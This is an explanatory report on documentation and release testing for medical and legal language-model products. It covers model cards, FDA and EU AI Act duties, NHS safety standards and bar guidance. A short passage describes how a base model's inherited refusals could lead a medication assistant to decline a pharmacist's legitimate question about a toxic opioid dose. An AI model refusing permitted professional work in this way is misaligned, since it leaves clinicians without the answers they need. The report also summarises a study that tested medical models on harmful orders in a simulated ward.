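# Documentation and release testing for language models used in medicine and law

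## The products, the people responsible and the documents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how writing continues, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters. A domain-specific language model is one adapted for work in a single field, such as medicine or law. Its answers can read well and still be wrong, and a wrong dose or a misdescribed judgment can harm a patient or a client. Buyers and users rely on a product's documentation to learn what the developer tested, where the product fails and who must check its output. Release tests supply the evidence for that documentation. The developer sets a pass mark in advance and tests the exact version it means to release.

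The company that sells such a product has usually not trained the underlying general model, called the base model here. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, observed in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) that application developers are usually different organisations from the developers of the general models they adapt. The product, which is what the professional uses, consists of the base model and its instructions, document sources, filters and screen design.

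### From base model to product

Developers adapt a base model in three main ways, and many products combine them.

The first is further training, or fine-tuning. The developer trains the base model on additional examples, such as exam questions with answers or summaries of judgments, to adjust its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) lists Google's Med-PaLM 2 and the open-source MedAlpaca among fine-tuned medical models. The adjustment can be small. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models for healthcare, law and finance by training add-ons amounting to 0.24% to 0.41% of each model's parameters.

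With retrieval, the product searches a document collection for each question and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt, the text that the base model receives. The base model writes an answer from these passages, and its parameters do not change. The answer therefore depends on the collection, its date and the quality of the search as well as on the base model.

A developer can also use only instructions and filters, without further training. Standing instructions precede every user question, and separate checks block or alter certain questions and answers. Instructions alone can achieve a good deal. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), researchers improved only the prompts they gave to GPT-4, a general model, and it outscored Med-PaLM 2 on medical question sets by a large margin. Newer models have long since replaced both.

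Two invented products serve as examples throughout. One, the medication assistant, answers hospital pharmacists' questions about doses and drug interactions in adult inpatients. It works from the hospital's formulary, a list of approved medicines with guidance on their use. Its developer has not trained the base model further. The product retrieves formulary entries, and the base model writes an answer from them. Standing instructions limit its answers to adult inpatients, and a filter checks that every dose in the answer also appears in the retrieved entry. The screen shows the entry beside the answer.

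The case-law assistant (invented) finds and summarises employment case law of England and Wales for employment lawyers. It searches a collection of judgments that ends on 30 June 2026, so the collection does not include later judgments, even those that overrule earlier ones in it. The developer has also fine-tuned the base model on summaries written by lawyers.

### Why a test of the base model does not describe the product

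Each layer that a developer adds can change the answers, sometimes for the worse. The experiments in *PolicyAlign* (2026) included two ways of training one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to follow safety policies. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, lowered its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 0.589 to 0.460. The other method lowered it to 0.573. A buyer who knew only the base model's score would have overestimated the first model's score by about 13 percentage points and the second's by less than two.

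Adaptation can also affect models in opposite directions. Paramkusham tested the fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to draw fluent but false answers. Gemma-2 2B's score fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after training for healthcare or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose by about 0.02 after training for law or finance. These models are very small, and the effects may differ in size in the larger models used in commercial products. Paramkusham's advice to measure again after every adaptation applies regardless of the size of the effects.

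Medical training does not reliably make a model safer either. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) compared 14 medically fine-tuned models with their base models by giving each one harmful orders in a simulated patient room, such as to give one patient another patient's medication. They found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training; some model families improved and others got worse. Controlling a robot in a simulated ward is very different from assisting a pharmacist, but comparing each model with its own base is the right way to isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

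Adaptation can also improve a product a great deal. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 US physicians compare answers without knowing which system had written them. The study compared OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical product, with the general models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The main set held 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence won a larger share of comparisons than it lost, by 24.7 percentage points on accuracy and 38.8 points on source quality. Each general model lost more often than it won on accuracy, GPT-5.5 by 21.1 points. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's results to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users.

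The company behind OpenEvidence supplied those questions and sent out the surveys, and about half the graders had accounts with it. On questions from HealthBench, a separate public test, OpenEvidence's accuracy margin fell to 14.1 points. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites a study with the opposite result, in which general models outperformed specialised clinical tools, and a reply arguing that limited benchmarks constrain that conclusion. Base-model scores could not settle the dispute because it concerns finished systems.

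The same caution applies in law. Paramkusham cites Dahl and colleagues, who found that general-purpose models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of verifiable questions about US case law. Those models are now old, but even a current figure would be a poor guide to the case-law assistant. A product that takes its case names from a collection of real judgments should seldom invent a case. It is more likely to summarise a real judgment wrongly or miss the relevant one, and testing the model without the collection doesn't measure either error.

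In its 2024 paper the FDA gave an example similar to the medication assistant. A conventional app takes the names of a herb and a drug and returns any interactions reported in the literature, and the FDA generally treats such an app as low risk. If a developer builds the same app on a generative model with weak controls, it may recommend a different combination, which is treatment advice outside the app's purpose, or describe an interaction incorrectly. Only a test with the controls in place can show whether they work. In August 2026 the FDA suggested a similar approach in a discussion paper. The agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured" for real use, rather than the base model alone (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical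 Devices*, the FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance.

### Who is responsible and what each can know

The base-model developer knows how it trained the model, what data it used, how the model performed in its own tests, and when it plans to change or withdraw a version. It does not know the hospital's formulary or the pharmacist's question, and may not know that a hospital product uses its model.

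The product developer sets the intended use, writes the instructions, chooses the documents and filters, and runs the release tests. It is the only party that can describe the finished product in full, but it knows little about the base model. The FDA noted in 2024 that manufacturers may struggle to get details of a base model's architecture, training methods and data, and MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in 2026 that the regulator can face the same difficulty. Even so, the FDA's 2024 paper repeats its older guidance that a manufacturer using off-the-shelf software gives up control of the software's life cycle but "still bears the responsibility" for the device.

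This blind spot matters especially for refusals. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the August discussion paper, lists refusal behaviour and content policies among the safety-critical characteristics that a base model may influence. If the base model's developer has trained it to decline questions about poisoning, the medication assistant might decline a pharmacist's legitimate question about the toxic dose of an opioid, and the assistant's developer would probably discover this only by testing.

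One proposal in the discussion paper is for base-model developers to voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, including training-data sources, known failure modes, health-related test results and commitments about updates. A product developer could refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. The FDA's reviewers might then know more about the base model than the product developer does, and the developer would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

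The deploying organisation (a hospital, law firm or court) knows its own users, software and working routines, and how its patients or cases differ from those in the developer's tests. Hall Render suggests that such organisations plan for local validation, user training, escalation pathways and incident reporting. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is asking how manufacturers, clinicians and institutions should divide the monitoring of products after release.

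The professional knows the patient or the case, and is often the only person who sees both the question and the answer. A pharmacist may know that a patient's kidney function fell overnight, even though the product never received that information. But the professional cannot tell from one good answer how often the product is wrong. The patient or client can supply facts that nobody else has, such as their use of a herbal remedy or what a manager said in an unrecorded conversation, but may not know that anyone consulted a language model.

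The FDA's papers cover only medical devices. A legal product has much the same chain, with a law firm, barristers' chambers or a court in place of the hospital.

### The documents

A reader who assesses one of these products may meet five kinds of document.

| Document | Contents | Usual author | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Short, structured account of what a model or product is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails | Base-model developer or product developer | Product developers, buyers, professionals |
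| System card | Longer account of a large general model and its safeguards, with the risks its developer looked for and the measures it took | Base-model developer | Product developers, researchers, regulators |
| Instructions for use | Directions and warnings for the finished product | Product developer | Professionals and those who train them |
| Technical file | Full record of design, risk analysis and test results | Product developer | Regulators and auditors |
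| Safety case | Structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use | Product developer, sometimes with the deploying organisation | Safety reviewers, regulators |

A technical file and a safety case can draw on the same test results. The file holds the results, and the safety case explains why they are good enough for a particular use, such as with adult inpatients at one hospital. The law and professional rules determine whether a developer must produce any of these documents.

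Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), proposing a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. Their template had nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. It also had a place for out-of-scope uses, modelled on warning labels for food and toys. They filled in example cards for a program that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments.

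The term "model card" now covers documents about base models and documents about the products built on them. The Coalition for Health AI, or CHAI (2024), whose working group included hospitals and technology companies, drafted an "applied model card" for a health product in its setting and expressly not for a general base model. The vendor or the hospital's own developers fill in the name and version of any base model, the intended users, the uses to avoid and whether a human must oversee the output. Hospitals can use the card when buying products. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions model cards as a way for base-model developers to inform the FDA. A hospital that receives a "model card" should therefore check first whether it describes the base model or the product.

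It should also check for sections left blank. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, cite audits of the model-sharing site Hugging Face in which many projects had left the limitations and evaluation sections empty. Patients and clients may get little from even a complete card. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

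### The four statements

Whatever the document, a professional needs four statements from it.

The evaluated scope is the part of the intended use that the release tests covered, along with the version and configuration tested. For the medication assistant, it might read: "We tested version 1.0 on dosing and interaction questions about adult inpatients, using the formulary of 1 September 2026."

An unsupported scenario is a use for which the developer makes no claim because the developer did not test it, the product failed the test, or the developer excluded it. For the case-law assistant, the developer might write, "We make no claim for questions about Scottish law, which we did not test."

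The refusal boundary is the line beyond which the product declines to answer or sends the user elsewhere. It may not match the set of unsupported scenarios, which are those that lack evidence, because a product may answer an unsupported question fluently unless its developer has built it to decline. An example for the medication assistant is "The product declines to give a dose for a patient under 18 and directs the pharmacist to the paediatric pharmacy team."

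The human-review boundary is the set of outputs that a qualified person must check before anyone acts on them. Neither Mitchell and colleagues' template nor CHAI's draft has a separate field for refusals, but CHAI's draft covers human oversight. A useful entry includes both the person responsible and the check they must make. The entry for the case-law assistant could read, "A lawyer must read the cited paragraphs of every judgment before relying on the summary in advice or in a document for a tribunal."

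## What medical regulation requires

A developer's legal duty to document a medical product depends first on whether the product counts as a medical device. In the United States, many tools that look up guidance for clinicians do not count as devices. The European Union (EU) defines medical devices more broadly, and England has safety standards for health software that apply whether or not the software is a device.

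### The device threshold in the United States

US law treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device unless an exclusion applies. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a professional decide on a patient's care. A product falls outside the definition only if its intended purpose meets four conditions:

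1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

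The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another on 29 January. The guidance is final but, like other FDA guidance, not binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought some of its limits had no basis in the statute. The FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

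The FDA still considers software that gives a professional a specific treatment instruction, rather than options to weigh, to have a device function. But it now says it will not enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a tool that recommends one approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. Such a tool is still legally a device, so its developer is relying on an enforcement policy that the FDA could withdraw.

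Whether the medication assistant (invented) is excluded depends on the question it is answering. It works from typed text and formulary entries, with no images or signals. Its interaction answers resemble one of the FDA's examples of excluded software, in which a professional enters several drug names and reads about known interactions. Its dose answers are less certain to be excluded, because none of the FDA's examples gives a clinician a drug dose, and a single figure could count as a specific treatment instruction. The developer could argue that only one dose is clinically appropriate, but would be wise to ask the FDA before release.

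Urgency can change whether software counts as a device, even when the drug is the same. The FDA excludes software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart medicine. Software that assesses the likelihood of digoxin poisoning from a patient's symptoms and blood level, and indicates an antidote for those at high risk, is a device. The FDA reasons that a professional under time pressure is unlikely to review the basis of a recommendation. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which grows when there is little time to consider anything else. A developer that wants to keep the medication assistant outside the definition therefore has both a legal and a clinical reason to exclude emergencies from its intended use.

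The exclusion also covers only software for professionals. If the developer offered the same assistant to patients, it would be a device. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk software.

### The test of independent review

The condition about independent review affects documentation most directly. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended use, users and patients, and the input the software needs. The labelling should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the software, including the data it relied on and the results of any clinical studies. A professional should be able to judge from this whether the data represent their own patients. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing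 or unexpected in the input.

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what the professional can see. Both products, one for cancer and one for depression, rank approved treatments by searching a database of clinical studies for patients with a similar diagnosis and demographics, and neither is for urgent decisions. The cancer product provides the full study reports, briefly describes each study's strength, and identifies the studies that best match the patient, and the FDA places it outside the device definition. The depression product does not provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, and the FDA treats it as a device.

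A large dataset does not make up for missing information. In another example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The labelling states the software's intended use and users and summarises its performance. But the software is still a device, because the professional cannot tell which details it took from the record, whether the developer kept its development and validation data separate, or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

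The guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one approach that labelling might describe, and was not written with language models in mind. Retrieval helps a product meet the test. The medication assistant shows the formulary entry beside its answer, so a pharmacist can check the dose against its source. But the pharmacist cannot check an entry that the search failed to find. If the assistant misses a warning about kidney disease, the answer may match everything on the screen and still be unsafe. The developer also cannot describe base-model training data that the supplier has not disclosed. The FDA accepts other ways of enabling independent review but has not said in the guidance whether a source passage and a set of product tests would be enough for a language model.

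### What the FDA asks of a device

A device manufacturer must provide labelling with adequate directions for use. For a prescription device, the labelling must enable a licensed practitioner to use it safely and for its intended purposes. Many devices also need a marketing submission, the application that a manufacturer sends to the FDA before sale. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) proposes what the labelling and the submission should contain for AI products.

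Under the draft, labelling would state that the device uses AI, explain how, and describe the inputs, the meaning of the output and the intended degree of automation. The manufacturer would describe the development data and the test data separately, giving the sources, study sites, sample size and method of deciding the correct answer for each. For the testing, it would also give the main outcome measures and the performance criteria set in advance. Results would include confidence intervals to show statistical uncertainty and, where appropriate, breakdowns by sex, age, ethnicity, disease severity and site.

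The manufacturer would also list all known limitations, including those too minor for a formal warning. One FDA example is a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A clinician would benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that diagnosis. The recommendations also cover definitions, because a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field labelled "sex", with one recording sex at birth and the other what patients report. The instructions may need to specify which the model expects.

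Much of this applies to language models, but the suggested measures fit less well. They include sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test finds, and specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. These suit a program that says whether a scan shows a tumour. An answer about a drug interaction can be right about severity, wrong about management and missing an alternative, which a single true-or-false count can't capture. The labelling list also has no separate entry for refusals, so a developer would have to think of including them under limitations or the explanation of output.

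In addition to the labelling, the FDA recommends that the submission include a risk management file and sections on data management, model development, validation, monitoring after release and cybersecurity. The manufacturer should also show how the user works with the device, for instance through screenshots, sample reports or a recorded demonstration, so that reviewers can see whether a warning appears when a user needs it. If the manufacturer relies on that warning to reduce a risk, it should put its analysis of whether the warning works in a separate part of the submission.

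A model card is optional, but the FDA suggests in its draft guidance that manufacturers may find one helpful for organising information in the labelling. The draft includes a basic format for users and health care providers, covering intended use, intended users and the evidence for safety and effectiveness. It also includes a completed example in a public summary of a 510(k) submission, the route for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

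The FDA had not finalised the 2025 draft by October 2026. For fiscal 2026, the agency had put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the final version had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, the subject of its August discussion paper. Until the FDA issues a final version of the 2025 draft, a manufacturer can use the draft as a guide to what reviewers may ask for, but should not describe its contents as requirements.

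### The federal model card rule and its removal

Another US government agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required something close to a model card, including for some tools that were not devices. ONC runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. The programme is voluntary, but the National Law Review reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products. ONC's HTI-1 rule gave developers of certified software until 31 December 2024 to make a set of facts about their predictive tools, called "source attributes", available to users.

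There were 31 for each predictive tool, in nine groups. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) contains the text of the criterion.

| Group | Number | What users had to be able to find |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding source, what the output is and its type, such as a prediction or a recommendation |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
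| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, situations and populations to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | 4 | How the developer selected training data, which personal characteristics the tool uses, whom the data represent and how relevant they are to the intended setting |
| Fairness | 2 | Steps taken to make the output fair and to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from another source, where, on which patients and how |
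| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on internal and external data; any studies of effects on outcomes |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How, and how often, the developer monitors validity and fairness; results on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and how it corrects poor performance |

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the information had to be in plain language and available on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools. The rule did not require external testing, and a developer with no external results could mark that information as unavailable. This could still help a buyer, who would learn that nobody had tested the tool on another hospital's data.

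ONC explained that the rule covered predictive tools that a certified developer offered as part of its certified product, even if another company had built them. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* predicted that it would cover language models that a certified developer supplied for decision support. The medication assistant would probably have needed the 31 attributes if the hospital's record supplier offered it as part of certified software. The rule would not have applied if the assistant's developer sold it directly to the hospital as a separate product.

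ONC at first encouraged clinicians to use the information. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told them to say to their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" But in December 2025, ONC proposed a broad reduction in certification requirements. It released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that ONC had scaled back the overall proposal considerably. The final rule still removed the source attributes and the risk-management duty.

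The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the general effective date at 60 days after publication, which is Sunday 27 December, and delays three amendments until 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a health-technology blog, gives 28 December, the next working day, for both removals. As of early December, the old requirements still apply for a few more weeks.

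According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Tom Keane, the head of ONC, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling." The health department estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion, but this figure covers far more than model cards, since the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others.

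A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the attributes. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who govern and buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside. A committee could ask for the attributes before a tool went live and later compare the developer's claims with the tool's performance.

The commenters have the stronger argument here. A committee reads a card once, before signing a contract, so how often doctors open it during consultations is a poor measure of its value to the committee. ONC's cost figures raise a separate issue, and a committee that never asked for the attributes would have gained nothing from them. ONC also suggests that the FDA can oversee safety, but many decision-support tools fall outside FDA review because they meet the Cures Act's four conditions for not counting as devices. Nonalgorithmic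 points out that the nondiscrimination rule is the main federal protection left for those tools, and that rule addresses unfair treatment of patients, not whether a dose is correct.

Developers of such tools still have one regulatory reason to publish test information, since the FDA recommends a description of validation for products that rely on the exclusion. A hospital that wants more will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. It also advises hospitals to keep their own records of outputs that staff override. Records from a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted approval of treatment requests show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Approving treatment for payment is a different task from advising a pharmacist, but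 in both cases the hospital or payer needs such records to know how often people correct the system.

### The European Union

EU device law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for recommendations that a professional can review. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software was a medical device because it used a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The court was applying an earlier directive, but its reasoning remains important under the current Medical Device Regulation. An interaction checker that is exempt from device rules in the United States may therefore need full device documentation in the EU.

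The EU Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It requires the manufacturer to keep technical documentation, including evidence of software testing, and to carry out a clinical evaluation. The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, patients and users, and give warnings and performance information. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an independent assessment organisation, must examine it before sale.

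The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of duties. A device that contains AI and needs assessment by a notified body is "high-risk" under the Act. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the political agreement of 7 May 2026 keeps medical devices in this category, although some in the industry had hoped that the 2026 amendments would remove them. The Act calls an organisation a "provider" if it develops a system and sells it under its own name. This is normally the product developer.

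Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the amendments marked. Four articles and an annex contain the main rules on documents and testing.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before placing the system on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. The provider must also explain how it used, integrated or modified any pre-trained systems from other companies. For the medication assistant, this explanation would cover the base model, the instructions, the filter and the formulary. Annex IV also requires the test methods, the test data and their main characteristics, the measures of accuracy, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The provider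 must explain why its performance measures suit the system, so a base model's exam score alone would not be enough.

Authorities and notified bodies read the technical documentation. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deploying organisation instructions for use that state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy established in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. The instructions must also describe situations that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether in normal use or in "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

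Because the requirements include misuse, a developer cannot rely on a disclaimer alone. Suppose the medication assistant's documents exclude children. The developer can easily foresee that a pharmacist covering several wards may still ask about a 15-year-old. Writing "adults only" states the intended purpose, but the developer would also have to consider how the product responds to such a question and describe any risk that remains.

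Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The oversight measures can be built into the product, carried out by the deploying organisation, or both, and the provider describes them in the instructions. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and decide not to follow an answer. An instruction to "use professional judgement" would do little to meet these aims if a pharmacist could not see the source of a dose or had no time to read it.

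Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The Act sets no general pass mark, so a developer must decide what accuracy is appropriate for, for example, dosing questions in adult inpatients, and defend that choice in its documentation.

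Since August 2025, the Act has also required providers of general-purpose models, except those of some open-source models, to give information about their models to companies that build on them. This information would help those companies prepare the documentation described in Annex IV.

The European Union's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and certain uses by courts.

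The device rules continue to apply in the meantime, and both sets of duties will apply after that. Article 11 allows the manufacturer to prepare a single set of technical documentation that satisfies both. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reported that the May agreement would allow the European Commission to adopt later measures limiting AI Act requirements where the device rules already cover similar ground. A developer planning a release after August 2028 should watch for these measures, but it has little reason to delay its test plan, because the device rules already require evidence of performance and most of that evidence would also serve for Annex IV.

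### England

England places a separate duty on the hospital. Two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, cover health software used in the National Health Service (NHS) and adult social care. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as a legal requirement for developers, and its companion guide describes it as a legal requirement for adopting organisations. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* notes that the legal basis is the Health and Social Care Act 2012. The standards cover clinical decision support systems as well as patient records.

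Under DCB0129, the manufacturer must set up a process for managing clinical risk, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The main documents are a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient and the measures against each, and a safety case, called a clinical safety case report in the standard. DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to do similar work for its own setting.

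For the medication assistant, the developer might log the hazard that an answer leaves out a dose reduction for poor kidney function, along with the control, such as displaying the whole formulary entry, and test results showing how well the control works. The hospital would add hazards that the developer cannot see, such as an out-of-date formulary or night staff using the assistant with no specialist pharmacist to call. Neither standard requires a particular accuracy score or test for language models. A safety case could therefore have all the right headings but weak evidence, so the reader has to examine the tests behind it.

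Medical device manufacturers often follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. The AI and Digital Regulations Service, which advises NHS organisations and their suppliers, says these manufacturers must still complete DCB0129 where it applies, because ISO 14971 does not fully cover DCB0129's requirements. A product that counts as a medical device must also meet the UK's device regulations.

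NHS England is reviewing both standards. Its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* sets out the background, and a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England said it wanted the standards to remain practical and keep pace with technology, and that the responses would inform the revision. The existing duties still apply during the review, so a hospital buying the medication assistant should ask for the developer's current DCB0129 documents and prepare its own under DCB0160.

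### The requirements compared

The table covers the main documents in each jurisdiction as of December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Document | Who must produce it | Must it report testing? | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, medical devices | Labelling and, for many devices, a marketing submission | Manufacturer | Depends on the device and type of submission; the 2025 draft recommends test results in both | Labelling duties in force; AI guidance still a draft in October 2026 |
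| United States, decision support outside the device definition | No device labelling or submission; the FDA recommends a description of the software and its validation | Developer relying on the exclusion | Recommended, not required | Current guidance dated 29 January 2026 |
| United States, certified health record software | 31 source attributes for each predictive tool | Developer of the certified software | Yes, though it could mark external results as unavailable | From January 2025; removed from 28 December 2026 |
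| European Union, Medical Device Regulation | Technical documentation, clinical evaluation and instructions for use | Manufacturer | Yes | 26 May 2021 |
| European Union, AI Act, high-risk medical devices | Annex IV technical documentation and instructions for use | Provider, normally the product developer | Yes, with signed test reports in the file and accuracy levels in the instructions | 2 August 2028 |
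| European Union, AI Act, uses listed in Annex III | The same documents | Provider | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| England, DCB0129 | Hazard log and clinical safety case report | Manufacturer | Yes, as evidence that risk controls work; no set accuracy measure | In force; current edition from 2018, under review |
| England, DCB0160 | Hazard log and clinical safety case report for the local setting | Deploying organisation | Yes, as evidence for local risk controls | In force; current edition from 2018, under review |

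## What the legal profession and the courts require

Legal research and drafting software has no equivalent of the FDA or a notified body. No regulator in the United States or in England and Wales approves it before release. US state courts and bar authorities regulate lawyers, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales. The developer of the case-law assistant (invented) can therefore sell it without showing a regulator any test results. A solicitor who relies on a false summary from it must answer to the client, the court and the SRA.

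Under the SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (17 August 2026), solicitors are accountable for their work however they prepared it. The SRA sets the standards and lets each firm choose the tools and checks it uses to meet them. Goodman reported in the Law Society Gazette in June 2026 that law will be the first sector to join the UK government's AI Growth Labs, a scheme that aims to speed up AI development by helping companies work within existing rules.

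### The duties and the information they call for

The main American guidance is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in July 2024. The ABA is a voluntary association, and its opinions interpret model rules of conduct that states adopt with their own changes. The opinion is not binding, but state bodies draw on it. For example, the Alabama State Bar cites it in its own opinion, which concludes that AI creates no new ethical duties and that existing duties still apply. Opinion 512 also covers fees and communication with clients, but four other duties matter more for a product's documentation.

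The duty of competence requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do. How much the lawyer needs to check the output depends on the tool and the task. For example, the ABA says that a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller batch of contracts and found them accurate. The ABA also suggests that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, especially if the lawyer has experience with it.

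A lawyer can make that judgement only with information from the developer. For the case-law assistant, this includes the kinds of question in the release tests, the errors testers found and the version they tested. The developer should also announce changes to the base model, because a lawyer who got good results from one version may not get them from the next.

**Confidentiality.** In Opinion 512, the ABA advises lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from its inputs. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The SRA expects firms to check that client data stays in a secure environment that unauthorised third parties can't access, and that the provider doesn't keep it longer than necessary. It also warns that paid tools, like free ones, can carry risks.

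The developer should name every company that receives a lawyer's question, including the supplier of the base model, and state how long each one keeps it and whether any of them trains models on it, because a law firm cannot discover these facts by using the product. In 2026 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals in the UK, observed that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. The SRA warns that the client may then permanently lose legal professional privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer from the other side.

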